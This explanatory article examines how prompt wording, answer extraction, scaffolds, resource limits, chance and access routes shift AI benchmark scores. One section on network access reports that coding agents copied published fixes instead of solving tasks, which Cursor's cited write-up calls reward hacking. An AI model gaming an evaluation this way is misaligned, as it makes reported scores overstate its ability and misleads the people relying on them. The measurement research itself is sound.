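# How well stated evaluation criteria predict the scores AI models receive

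## How written criteria become a score

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI model and a way of marking its output. An evaluation with fixed tasks that many models take is usually called a benchmark. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, companies consult them when choosing one, and researchers use them to track progress in the field. Most readers know a benchmark through a short description, which might give the number of questions, their subject and the rule that each correct answer earns one mark. The stated criteria in that description are the task, the scoring rule and, if there is one, the rubric, which is a written list of criteria a grader uses to mark an answer.

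To get a score from written criteria, someone has to turn the questions into prompts, run the model, find the answer in its output and grade it. Descriptions of evaluations often leave out how these steps were done. How well the criteria predict the score therefore depends on how much these unstated choices affect it, and on whether the grader applies the criteria as written.

### Kinds of criteria and graders

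The simplest criterion is an answer key. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, has one correct number for each problem, and a model gets the mark if its answer matches that number exactly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 81.3 percent used exact matching for at least part of their scoring.

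Programming benchmarks usually rely on a test suite, a set of small programs that check whether code works as it should. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model reports of real bugs in open-source Python projects. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

Longer answers with no single correct form need a rubric. Some rubrics attach points to each criterion. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the medical benchmark HealthBench, the grader sees a conversation and one criterion, preceded by its point value, and returns only whether the last answer meets the criterion. Other rubrics define levels. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that talk with patients, scores each of six dimensions from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark. Someone who had read only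 the 102 individual criteria behind the scale would not guess that an inapplicable dimension gets a 4 by default, and so counts as a pass.

In pairwise preference grading, a person or a model compares two answers to the same request, such as two summaries of one article, and picks the better one. The evaluated model's score is based on how often its answers win, not on an absolute standard. The stated criterion may be only the question "which is better?", which leaves the grader to decide nearly all of what "better" means.

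A grader is whatever assigns the mark, and Anthropic distinguishes between code, model and human graders. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it rejects valid answers in forms its programmer did not foresee. A model judge (a language model used as a grader) can grade free text, but it may mark the same answer differently the second time and needs calibration against human marks. Expert human graders are slow and expensive, but they set the standard for the other two. Only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used a model judge. That share has probably grown since. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), treats automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to the field.

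### The evaluation pipeline

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the whole path from questions to reported number as one nested formula:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

m is the model and S(m) is the score it receives. The other letters are the stages of the evaluation pipeline, applied from the inside of the formula outwards. D is the dataset, P the prompt specification, I the inference procedure (how the model is run), E the extraction and scoring of the model's answers, and A the aggregation of many marks into one figure. In the original formula, every letter except m also has a subscript b, because each benchmark has its own version of each stage.

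GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is a useful example of the formula because Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, has compared how four public software libraries handle it. All four use the same D, which consists of the questions, four options for each, and the answer key, but P differs. One library tells the model to finish with a line containing "Answer:" and a letter. Another asks only for the letter of the chosen option, and a third tells the model to think step by step but doesn't specify a format for the answer.

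At stage I, the model generates text under settings that the evaluator has chosen or inherited. One is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. The default temperatures in these libraries range from 0 to 1.0. Other settings are the maximum output length and the stop sequence, a string of characters that ends the output when it appears.

At stage E, a program called an extractor searches the text for the final answer, typically with a pattern that matches a letter in an expected place. A scoring rule then compares the result with the answer key. If the extractor finds nothing, the evaluator can count the question as wrong or drop it from the total, and the two policies can give very different percentages.

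Aggregation also requires a decision about how to combine results when a model attempts each task several times. An agent that succeeds on 75 percent of its attempts at every task, independently each time, has an average of 75 percent. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, known as pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. Anthropic recommends the "at least one" measure for tools where a single success is enough and the "all" measure for agents that customers depend on.

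When a model judge grades with a rubric, stage E contains a second pipeline, because the judge also has a prompt, settings and an output from which a program must extract the mark. *JHealthBench-L*, for example, reuses HealthBench's instructions to the judge but moves the conversation and the criterion from near the beginning to just before the final instruction. This changes the judge's input even though the rubric stays the same.

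Other formulas divide the process more coarsely. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes evaluation as selecting items, scoring the model on each and aggregating the results, and notes that many studies take the item scores as given. That is enough for research on which questions to ask, but it combines the stages that matter here (prompt, inference and extraction) under "scoring". Berriche and colleagues list nine separate settings: prompt template, chat formatting, decoding (how the model picks each next word), maximum output length, stop sequence, extraction rule, scoring rule, treatment of invalid answers and aggregation rule. A typical benchmark description covers the dataset, the scoring rule and perhaps one or two of the other settings.

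### An example with two models

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A answers 80 correctly but writes 10 of those 80 answers in the wrong format, such as "the second option" where the extractor expects the letter B. Its 20 wrong answers are in the right format. Model B answers 75 correctly and puts all 100 of its answers in the right format. The table shows three ways of scoring these outputs.

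| Extractor and treatment of unreadable answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient extractor that understands every answer | 80% | 75% |
| Strict extractor; unreadable answers count as wrong | 70% | 75% |
| Strict extractor; unreadable answers drop out of the total | 70 of 90, or 77.8% | 75% |

With a strict extractor, model A goes from leading by 5 percentage points to trailing by 5. Dropping the unreadable answers puts A back in front, but its score then matches neither the share of questions it knows the answer to nor its score under the strict rule. All three rows are consistent with a description that gives one mark for each correct answer.

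The table uses invented numbers to illustrate a real mechanism. Bean and colleagues note that 21.1 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed required specific output formats, which can themselves be hard for a model to produce. The effects can also be much larger than in the table. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that a single pipeline choice could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

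### What "predicting the score" can mean

Whether stated criteria predict scores is really three questions, and evidence on one of them may have no bearing on the others.

One question is whether the verdict follows from the criteria, which means that the rubric calls for that mark and a different rubric would have led to a different one. Consistent marks are not enough to show this. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of low-cost models grade answers to 24 open-ended examination questions, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2 percent of the variation in scores. But removing the criteria and levels from the rubric, while keeping the official answer, made no measurable difference. The judges may have needed only the official answer, in which case the criteria described the marks well but did not influence them.

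Another question, about reliability, is whether the score stays the same when something the criteria don't mention changes, such as the wording of the prompt or the extractor. The two-model example belongs here if the benchmark's description doesn't mention format. If the description says that an answer in any format other than the required one counts as wrong, then the stated criteria predict the scores of 70 and 75.

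Even so, scores of 70 and 75 would mislead anyone who wanted to know which model has the better command of the subject. That depends on construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning using word problems scored by exact match, and a fault in the problems or the scoring weakens any claim about reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two ideas from the social sciences to the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. A test should agree with other tests of the same concept (convergent validity), and it should agree less closely with tests of different concepts (discriminant validity). NIST, the US standards institute, makes a narrower distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions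 and accuracy on similar questions in general. A claim about similar questions is broader than one about the fixed set, but still much narrower than a claim about reasoning.

A benchmark can do well on the first two counts and badly on this one. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a simulated booking task and so got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen. The evaluation recorded a failure. That score followed from the criteria, and there is no reason to think that running the same grader again would have changed it, but the criteria were too narrow to cover what the model did.

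### Re-scoring and re-generation

A researcher can find out what affects a score by changing one stage of the pipeline and keeping the rest fixed. Berriche and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. In re-scoring, the researcher applies a different extractor, grader or aggregation rule to the model's saved outputs. In re-generation, the researcher changes something before or during the model's run, such as the prompt or the length limit, and the model produces new outputs.

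*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) shows how answer extraction and output length affect the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on GSM8K. Three extractors applied to the same saved outputs gave accuracies from 54.59 to 90.37 percent, so the whole spread of 35.78 percentage points came from extraction. When Verma raised the maximum output length from 8 tokens (word fragments) to 1,024, generating new answers each time, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 93.18 percent.

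Re-generation cannot isolate the grader's effect because the model's answers change along with the setting. Suppose the evaluator adds a sentence to model A's prompt requiring a letter on the last line. Every answer now has the right format, but the new wording also reduces the number of correct answers from 80 to 78. The score under the strict extractor rises from 70 to 78, combining a gain of 10 from formatting with a loss of 2 from the answers themselves. The evaluator cannot work out this split from the two scores alone. Outputs also vary by chance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that they vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. These problems don't cast doubt on an effect as large as Verma's 93 points, but evaluators need repeated runs before they can attribute a difference of two or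 three points to the setting.

Differences between graders can also be confused with differences between submissions. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the writing model produced a new submission for every run, so a gap between two graders' scores might have reflected differences in the work. The researchers therefore had all seven graders mark every first-round submission. The graders' scores still differed considerably, even for the same submissions.

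Re-scoring gives an exact result only for the outputs that are re-scored. A stricter extractor lowers model A's score by 10 points but leaves model B's unchanged. A model judge may also score the same output differently from one reading to the next, so comparing two judges requires repeat scores from each. Some scoring methods leave no text to re-score. For example, a multiple-choice benchmark can compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the letters A to D without letting it write an answer, and switching between that method and ordinary generation requires running the model again. Re-scoring also requires saved outputs, which is one reason the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of both the model and the judge.

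### Measures of agreement

Studies of these effects report some results in percentage points and others as measures of agreement. A correlation measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so it is 1 when two graders rank the models identically and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. R-squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that a statistical model accounts for using other quantities. With a single predictor and a straight line, it is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation.

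Graders can agree closely on these measures and still give different scores. If one grader scores every model exactly 20 points lower than another does, both the correlation and the rank correlation between them are 1. The seven graders of the data science projects often agreed on the order of the submissions but disagreed about the scores. Such differences matter little to someone choosing the best of several models, but a good deal to someone deciding whether a model reaches a pass mark.

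## Prompt wording and format

Stated criteria usually leave the prompt to the evaluator, who decides how to word the instruction, label the options and ask for the answer. Many of these choices don't change the meaning of the question, so someone who has read only the criteria would expect them not to affect the score.

The two prompts below contain the same question. The text around the question and its options comes from templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much prompts affect scores.

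```
After considering the options, choose the best possible answer.
Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
The following choices are available:
A: Oxygen
B: Carbon dioxide
C: Nitrogen
D: Helium
State your answer as:
'Answer: [choice]'
```

```
From the options below, select the response that you believe is correct.
Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
Choices to consider:
1. Oxygen
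2. Carbon dioxide
3. Nitrogen
4. Helium
Response:
```

A model that can answer the question correctly will probably reply "Answer: B" to the first prompt. It might reply "2" or "Carbon dioxide" to the second, and both are correct. An extractor that takes the first capital letter from A to D finds nothing in "2" and takes C from "Carbon dioxide", which is the answer key's letter for nitrogen. The model gives the same answer each time, but the prompt changes its parseability, meaning whether the extractor can find a valid answer in the output.

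Format can also change the answer itself. A language model predicts each next word from all the text before it, including colons and line breaks. Models can also favour an option letter or position regardless of the answer it holds, so reordering the options gives a different answer the advantage. Many evaluations put a few worked examples before the question (few-shot prompting), which adds another source of bias. According to research that Sadrieh (2026) reviews in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a model may favour the label that appears most often or most recently in the examples.

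Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, looked for this effect inside a model. They used a lookup task in which the model finds a key among the examples and returns the matching value. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, ranged from 0 to 95 percent depending on the character between the examples. The model's attention to the right key (a measure of how heavily it draws on that part of the input) was 25 percent higher with a line break than with a space. This suggests the character affected how the model processed the examples, as well as how it wrote the answer.

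### How far format can move a score

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic study of how prompt format affects accuracy. It uses a set of rules to generate equivalent formats that differ in separators, spacing, capital letters and list numbering, but not in wording. For each of 53 tasks, the researchers sampled 10 formats and tested several open models with the same few-shot examples. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats had a median of 7.5 percentage points and reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B. In a task about classifying stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent.

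Format also affected which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other had a 14 percent chance of leading by at least two points in a different format.

Su and colleagues found large effects in later models from an even smaller change. They varied only the character that separates the few-shot examples, testing 30 options that included commas, hash signs and line breaks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the spread was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The larger Llama-3.1-70B still had a spread of 16.1 points on MMLU and 40.0 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Its spread was only 2.6 points on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, so the spread on one benchmark may be a poor guide to the spread on another.

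In Su and colleagues' study, the MMLU score of OpenAI's GPT-4o ranged from 33.0 to 78.6 percent depending on the character used, but the question mark and the colon account for most of that 45.6-point spread. Without those two characters, the lowest score is 61.0 percent and the spread is 17.6 points. Su and colleagues also report that the choice of character can put any model in the lead. In their MMLU results for three small models, this is true only if each model can have a different character. When all three share one, Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the 30 characters, Gemma-2-9B leads with the other five, and Llama-3.1-8B never leads.

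When the prompt named the character that separated the examples, Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU score across all 30 characters rose from 49.7 to 63.9 percent.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to the whole prompt template. It compared four alternatives with the one fixed prompt that HELM, a Stanford benchmarking framework, typically uses for every model on its public leaderboard. The comparison covered six models and seven benchmarks, and the ranking changed on five of the benchmarks when each model had its best prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1 to 76.3 percent with HELM's prompt but trailed it by 78.4 to 80.6 percent with the best prompts. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so this reversal could be chance.

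Most of the improvement came from changing what the prompt asked for. Putting HELM's own instruction into a new template raised the average score only from 60.5 to 61.4 percent, and adding an instruction to reason step by step raised it to 66.2 percent. The template alone had much larger effects in some cases. On GPQA, the larger set from which GPQA-Diamond comes, it raised Llama 3.3 70B from 40.4 to 55.8 percent and lowered GPT-4o from 45.5 to 41.7 percent, which reversed their order.

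### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring rather than from the models. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each, and compared conventional scoring with a model judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and determined whether the two answers matched. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's conventional scores ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Rankings also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

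Two other results support this argument. Using the judge also reduced the standard deviation for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 to 1.8 points, so improvements in newer models cannot be the whole explanation. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the conventional extractor recognises equivalent expressions, rankings were about as stable without a judge as with one.

The comparison is weaker on the multiple-choice benchmarks because the conventional method compared option probabilities, while the judge read a written answer. Switching to the judge therefore meant generating new answers as well as changing the grader. The results show that sensitivity depends on the method, but not that an extractor discarded correct written answers. NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, offers cleaner evidence because both methods graded written answers, and rankings were again more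 stable with the judge.

Sclar and colleagues also compared two scoring methods. When the output had to begin with the expected answer, 24 percent of single changes to a prompt's format moved accuracy by at least five points. The figure was 11 percent when they compared the probabilities of the valid answers, a method that does not require extracting an answer from the output. Strict output matching therefore explains some of the large changes in accuracy, but not all of them.

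Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured parseability directly, which makes it possible to test Hua and colleagues' explanation on different data. Mehta varied the output wrapper, the part of the prompt that specifies the form of the answer. The five wrappers included plain text, a labelled field between markers, and JSON, a common format for structured data. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks five times with every wrapper, for a total of 140,000 outputs. An output that the extractor could not read counted as wrong. The index is a range:

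FSI(m, t) = max A(m, t, f) − min A(m, t, f)

A is the accuracy of model m on task t with wrapper f, and the maximum and minimum are taken over the five wrappers. A second index is calculated the same way for parseability. The table gives both indices as averages over the seven benchmarks.

| Model | Range in accuracy (points) | Range in parseability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
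| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4's accuracy fell to 0.7 percent with the JSON wrapper. The prompt specified JSON without markdown, a simple markup for formatting text, but 85.3 percent of the model's outputs began with a markdown code marker. The extractor could read only 2.8 percent of the outputs.

After Mehta adjusted for differences between models, tasks and wrappers, a fall of 10 points in parseability went with a fall of about 8 points in accuracy. This fits Hua and colleagues' explanation, but some of the relationship is arithmetic. Accuracy equals parseability multiplied by the accuracy of the readable answers, so it has to fall when parseability collapses. Someone would need to grade the unreadable outputs with a judge or by hand to find out how many were correct. Mehta also limited every output to 24 tokens, and one wrapper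 asked for reasoning before the answer, so some outputs may have been unreadable because they were cut off.

Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy varied by 2.4 points between wrappers, even though its parseability hardly changed. Parsing problems therefore explain little of this variation. The variation is small, though, and chance probably contributes to it, because the best of five noisy scores will be higher than the worst even if the wrapper has no effect.

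In Hua and colleagues' data, the average rank correlation for the four open models on GPQA-Diamond was only 0.50 when the judge did the grading. When people graded Gemma-2-9B's answers to 50 of these questions, only 52 percent of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge the figure was 86 percent. A model's total score can stay almost the same while individual answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Sadrieh likewise found that one template is rarely the best or worst for every question.

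How much the scoring method matters also depends on the task. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six open models with five prompt wordings and measured how much the score gap between two models changed from one wording to another. On problems about graphs (networks of points and links), the median change was 25 points when they took the answer from the model's first token and 5 points when they took it from the text after "ANSWER:". The same switch made almost no difference on questions about molecules and music.

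### Tool-using and newer models

Wording can also affect scores by changing whether a model uses a tool. In one of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's examples, Qwen3-8B was asked in five different wordings how many heavy atoms a molecule has, and it had access to a program that counts them. It called the program with four of the wordings and was right each time. With the fifth, it counted the atoms itself and got the answer wrong.

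The accuracy of a tool-using model with wording w is

acc(w) = a₀ + c(w) × (a₁ − a₀)

where c(w) is the share of attempts in which the model calls a tool, a₁ is its accuracy when it does, and a₀ is its accuracy when it does not. Suppose that a model is right 98 percent of the time with a call and 50 percent without. If a new wording reduces the share of attempts with a call from 90 to 50 percent, accuracy falls from about 93 to 74 percent. In practice a₀ and a₁ can also change with the wording.

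In the molecule tests, changing the prompt's wording moved the gap between two models by a median of 17 points when the models could call tools, but by only 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's result. With tools, 4 of the 15 pairs of models switched order in molecules, 4 in music and 2 in mathematics, counting only pairs in which each model led by more than five points under some wording. No pair switched order without tools. The wording that asked for the answer alone reduced tool calls the most in molecules, graphs and music, so a phrase about output format also affected how the models worked. A more lenient extractor can't correct this, because the final answers themselves are different.

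The tool-calling interface also matters. Three of the models called the tools in every molecule attempt when they could use their built-in format for tool calls, and the researchers no longer detected any extra sensitivity from tools. But in mathematics, where the tools gave only intermediate results, the share of attempts in which Qwen3-8B called a tool still ranged from 24 to 84 percent with the built-in format.

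Few measurements exist for frontier models released in 2026. Mehta (2026) and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested open models from 2025 or earlier. Aali and colleagues included commercial models, the newest from early 2025. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that later models are still sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools, even if they no longer need carefully made examples. That is plausible given the results for tool use, but effect sizes from older and smaller models are a poor guide to those in the best current ones.

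### One prompt or many

If the stated criteria don't specify a prompt, an evaluator can use one prompt for every model, find the best prompt for each model, or average each model's scores over several prompts. The table applies these three approaches to the accuracies that Aali and colleagues report for their five prompts. MedCalc-Bench tests medical calculations based on patient notes.

| Reading | GPT-4o on GPQA | Llama 3.3 70B on GPQA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini on MedCalc-Bench |
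|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's fixed prompt | 45.5% | 40.4% | 21.0% | 34.0% |
| Best prompt for each model | 52.5% | 56.3% | 35.3% | 34.7% |
| Average over five prompts | 47.4% | 52.2% | 29.1% | 34.1% |

On GPQA, GPT-4o leads with HELM's prompt but trails both on average across prompts and when each model has its best prompt. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini leads by 13 points with HELM's prompt and by 5 on average, but the two models are nearly tied when each has its best prompt.

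Evaluating models with a single fixed prompt takes few resources and is easy to reproduce. HELM uses simple prompts to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations" (quoted in Aali et al.). But giving every model the same prompt is unfair if it happens to suit one of them better than the others. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's performance on one model was only weakly related to its performance on another. They still consider one format reasonable for someone building a product who only needs a prompt that works well in that product.

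A model's score with its best prompt is a better guide to what the model can do after tuning. That score is harder to justify as a basis for ranking, because a developer who tries more prompts has more chances of a high score, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Aali and colleagues limit this problem by choosing the wording and examples in their prompts on separate data. But they warn that leaderboards could invite gaming unless they standardise prompts, report how much prompt searching was done, or summarise results over several prompts.

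When criteria don't specify a prompt, an average score across several prompts fits them better than the alternatives, because the criteria don't favour any one wording. The average still depends on which prompts are chosen. Three of Aali and colleagues' five prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, and a different mix would change Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average of 29.1 percent considerably. It is clearer to average over formats that make the same request and to report the effect of changing the request separately.

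Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across formats, to show readers how much the choice of format could affect a score. But ranges are hard to compare between studies because they tend to grow as researchers try more prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski increased the number of wordings from five to ten, the range for tool-using models on tasks involving molecules grew by a median factor of 2.88.

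Testing many prompts also takes a lot of computation. Sclar and colleagues reduce this with a method that searches first for the best format and then for the worst. It runs each format on small batches of questions and gives more batches to the likeliest candidates. With 51,200 test runs over 320 formats, it estimated the spread between the best and worst formats' scores to within one point. Dividing the runs equally among the formats gave an error of up to four points.

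A fixed prompt gives a fair measurement if the benchmark publishes it as part of the task, because the prompt is then one of the stated criteria. Otherwise, an average over plausible formats, reported with parseability, matches the criteria more closely. A single prompt often gives the same ranking as the average. Among Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tool-using models, a single wording ordered 76 percent of pairs in music and 85 percent in molecules the same way as the average of all five wordings. When they chose the best model with one wording and tested it with the other four, they lost an average of three points of accuracy in music and less than one point in the other subjects.

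## Scaffolds, hardware, access and chance

In an agent evaluation, the model works through each task in many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, it reads files, runs commands and edits code before submitting a fix. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, gives the model its tools, controls how much of its earlier work it sees, and runs it in a loop until it finishes or reaches a limit. The model's commands run in a container, an isolated environment with a set amount of memory and processing power.

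The stated criteria rarely cover the scaffold, the time, token and memory limits, internet access or the sampling settings. Two evaluators can therefore test the same model on the same task under different conditions.

### Memory and time limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system at first shut down any container that exceeded this amount, even briefly, while the service behind the public leaderboard allowed short overruns. Anthropic's scores didn't match the leaderboard's, and up to 6 percent of its tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

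The company then compared six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, using the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent under strict enforcement to 2.1 percent at three times the recommended resources and 0.5 percent with no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

Up to three times the recommended amount, the success rate changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, more than two points of the increase would be unexplained. Anthropic attributes this to agents being able to use memory-intensive approaches, such as installing large software libraries.

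In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing the standard Python libraries for data science. Under the strict memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory. The limit therefore affects which approach scores, although the task description favours neither.

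The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cut-off, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses the same approach for its time, memory and processor limits, and had fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

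Time limits can matter as much as memory. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing both limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised success rates by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out. According to the same paper, slow responses from the model's server and slow downloads also use up the agent's time, so an agent on a busy system has less time to work.

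The effect of a deadline also depends on whether unfinished work is graded. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 642 tasks from a revised version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Agents had 50 minutes per task, and whatever code existed at the deadline was graded. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.9 percent, with 65 of its passes coming from the 78 runs that reached the deadline. If those runs had counted as failures, it would have scored about 85 percent.

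Re-scoring saved runs can't fully measure the effect of a time limit. *AlphaDiana* (2026) re-scored attempts at questions with checkable answers as if the limit had been shorter. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, at least one shorter limit preserved 99 percent of the original accuracy. But an agent may work differently when it knows it has less time. When *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, changed the limit and told the agents about it, both the time they spent and their scores changed.

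### Chance and the two-point lead

Scores also vary when nothing in the setup changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, and scores still varied at temperature zero.

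Small differences early in a run can change its outcome. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. It then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. The first run ended with code in the wrong place and failed, while the second fixed the bug.

Suppose two equally good agents each have one run, and the standard deviation of each agent's score is 1.5 points. The standard deviation of the gap between their scores is √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one agent will lead by at least two points about 35 percent of the time. If one agent is truly two points better, it will still score lower in about 17 percent of comparisons.

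A two-point lead from single runs is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about nine runs per agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true two-point difference at the 5 percent significance level. Detecting a one-point difference with the same probability requires 36 runs per agent.

These figures are for agents that solved less than two-thirds of the tasks. Chance has less room to affect an agent that solves nearly everything. If results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation between runs is at most

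√(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the average success rate and N is the number of tasks. For an agent that solves 99 percent of 642 tasks, this is about 0.4 points. Small tests have the opposite problem. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.3 percent on 15 customer-service tasks and 86.7 percent when the researchers repeated the test with identical settings. The difference was two tasks.

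A system's hardware adds uncertainty to its scores, and repeated runs on that system don't reveal this effect. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points on agent leaderboards unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

### Network access and published fixes

SWE-bench and its successors use bugs that programmers have already fixed, so an agent with internet access or the project's full history may be able to find the published fix. The test suite gives a copied fix the same score as an original one.

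Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding product, measured how much this affects scores. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an AI auditor that read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions relied on a fix the agent had found. Cursor then removed the projects' history, blocked network access except for downloading software packages, and reran the models. The table shows the scores on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

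| Benchmark and model | Standard setup | Restricted setup | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro: Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Pro: Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Multilingual: Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Multilingual: Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| Multilingual: GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Multilingual: Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

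The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark. On Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led it by about 3 points in the standard setup but trailed by more than 4 in the restricted one.

The auditor's figure overstates how much Opus 4.8 needed the published fixes. If 63 percent of its successes relied on them, that was about 55 percent of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks unaided. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Pro. A frontier model copied fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked.

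Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as the company's CursorBench. But the score of Cursor's own model fell the most on SWE-bench Pro, and Dan and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. The size of the effect is less certain. Cursor used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench removed later project history, and agents looked for fixes more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Blocking legitimate uses of the web may also have caused some of the fall.

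### API and chatbot scores

Evaluators usually reach a model through its API, a connection that lets other software send it prompts, while most people use a chatbot. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared API and chatbot scores for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. They sent identical prompts through both, five times each, and extracted and graded all the answers the same way. They turned off chat history and memory, and disabled tools where they could.

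All seven systems were more accurate on average through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points each and 3.4 points overall. Gaps on single benchmarks could be much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user.

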